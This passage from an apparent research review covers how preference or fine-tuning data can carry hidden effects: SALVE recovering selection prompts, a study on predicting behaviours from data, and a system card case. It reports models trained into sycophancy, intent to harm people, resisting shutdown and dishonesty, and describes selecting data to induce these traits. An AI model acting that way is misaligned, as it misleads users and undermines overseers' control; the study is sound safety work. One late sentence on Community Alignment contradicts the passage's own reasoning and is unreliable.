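The researchers then used Aden-Ali and colleagues' approach to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, an older preference collection. One selection was meant to make models sycophantic and another to make them misaligned, in the sense of wanting to harm people. DPO on these pairs increased the intended trait compared with DPO on a random subset. The researchers ran SALVE three times for each of five student models, with random subsets as a control.

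A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the student's behaviour would change. A separate judge then scored the prompt by checking whether any guess matched the intended trait. For almost all the student models, at least one of the three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. Prompts from the random subsets were almost always generic and scored near zero.

The recovered prompts mix accurate descriptions with invented details. One from the sycophancy data includes "I will only compliment you", followed by a claim to be very judgemental about carbs. Someone auditing an unknown dataset would have to decide which descriptions, and which of the three runs, to trust. The near-zero scores on random data suggest that SALVE rarely reports these traits when nobody has selected for them, which is encouraging.

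Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to have hidden effects. They note that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most salient effect. In ordinary preference data, that effect could easily be length or formatting, and a weaker effect such as the one in Dolci might not appear in the prompt. Hu and colleagues call cases like Dolci a natural next step.

### Predicting side effects from examples

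Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people can predict a dataset's hidden effects by reading it. They used 64 supervised fine-tuning datasets, not preference datasets. Machine-learning researchers read examples from a dataset and chose which of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, training on it would cause. The study kept 168 predictions from 21 participants and excluded four other people who failed an attention check.

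| | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Predicted the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance is as high as 50% in the first row because many datasets caused several behaviours. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers beyond the 57% were also "resisting shutdown". The second row therefore measures skill better, and the model's lead over the researchers is large there too.

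The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each prediction and saw ten examples unless they asked for more. A longer audit might do better, but these results give little reason to trust a quick look through the data. They also show that a language model can predict some effects that people miss. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) likewise found that many cases of broad misalignment from fine-tuning are predictable before training, though not yet reliably enough to decide which data to use. A third approach, Bhalla and colleagues' predictions from SAE features, is the only one of the three tested on preference data.

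### How common hidden effects are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

The misaligned behaviour did not recur when Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Opus 4.8 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. But Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it ended with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

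Anthropic does not describe this as preference data, and does not make clear whether a careful reader could have predicted the dishonesty. A link between hard bargaining and dishonesty wouldn't surprise many people. The case is good evidence that ordinary training can have serious unintended effects, but weaker evidence that those effects were invisible in the data.

Results from deliberately selected data are weak evidence of how often hidden effects arise by accident. The selected subsets of Tulu 2.5 contained about 3% of the available pairs, and SALVE reported almost nothing for random subsets of the same size. Strong hidden effects are therefore probably uncommon in data that nobody has selected for them, unless something else makes the small influences push in the same direction. In Dolci, this happened because the same two models produced the preferred and rejected responses in 125,000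 pairs. A single LLM judge that labels an entire dataset could plausibly have a similar effect.

By this reasoning, the risk should be lower for a dataset like Arena, where the responses come from many models and the labels from many people, whose quirks are more likely to cancel out. It should also be lower for Community Alignment, because one model wrote all the responses. The experiments so far haven't tested these predictions on either dataset.
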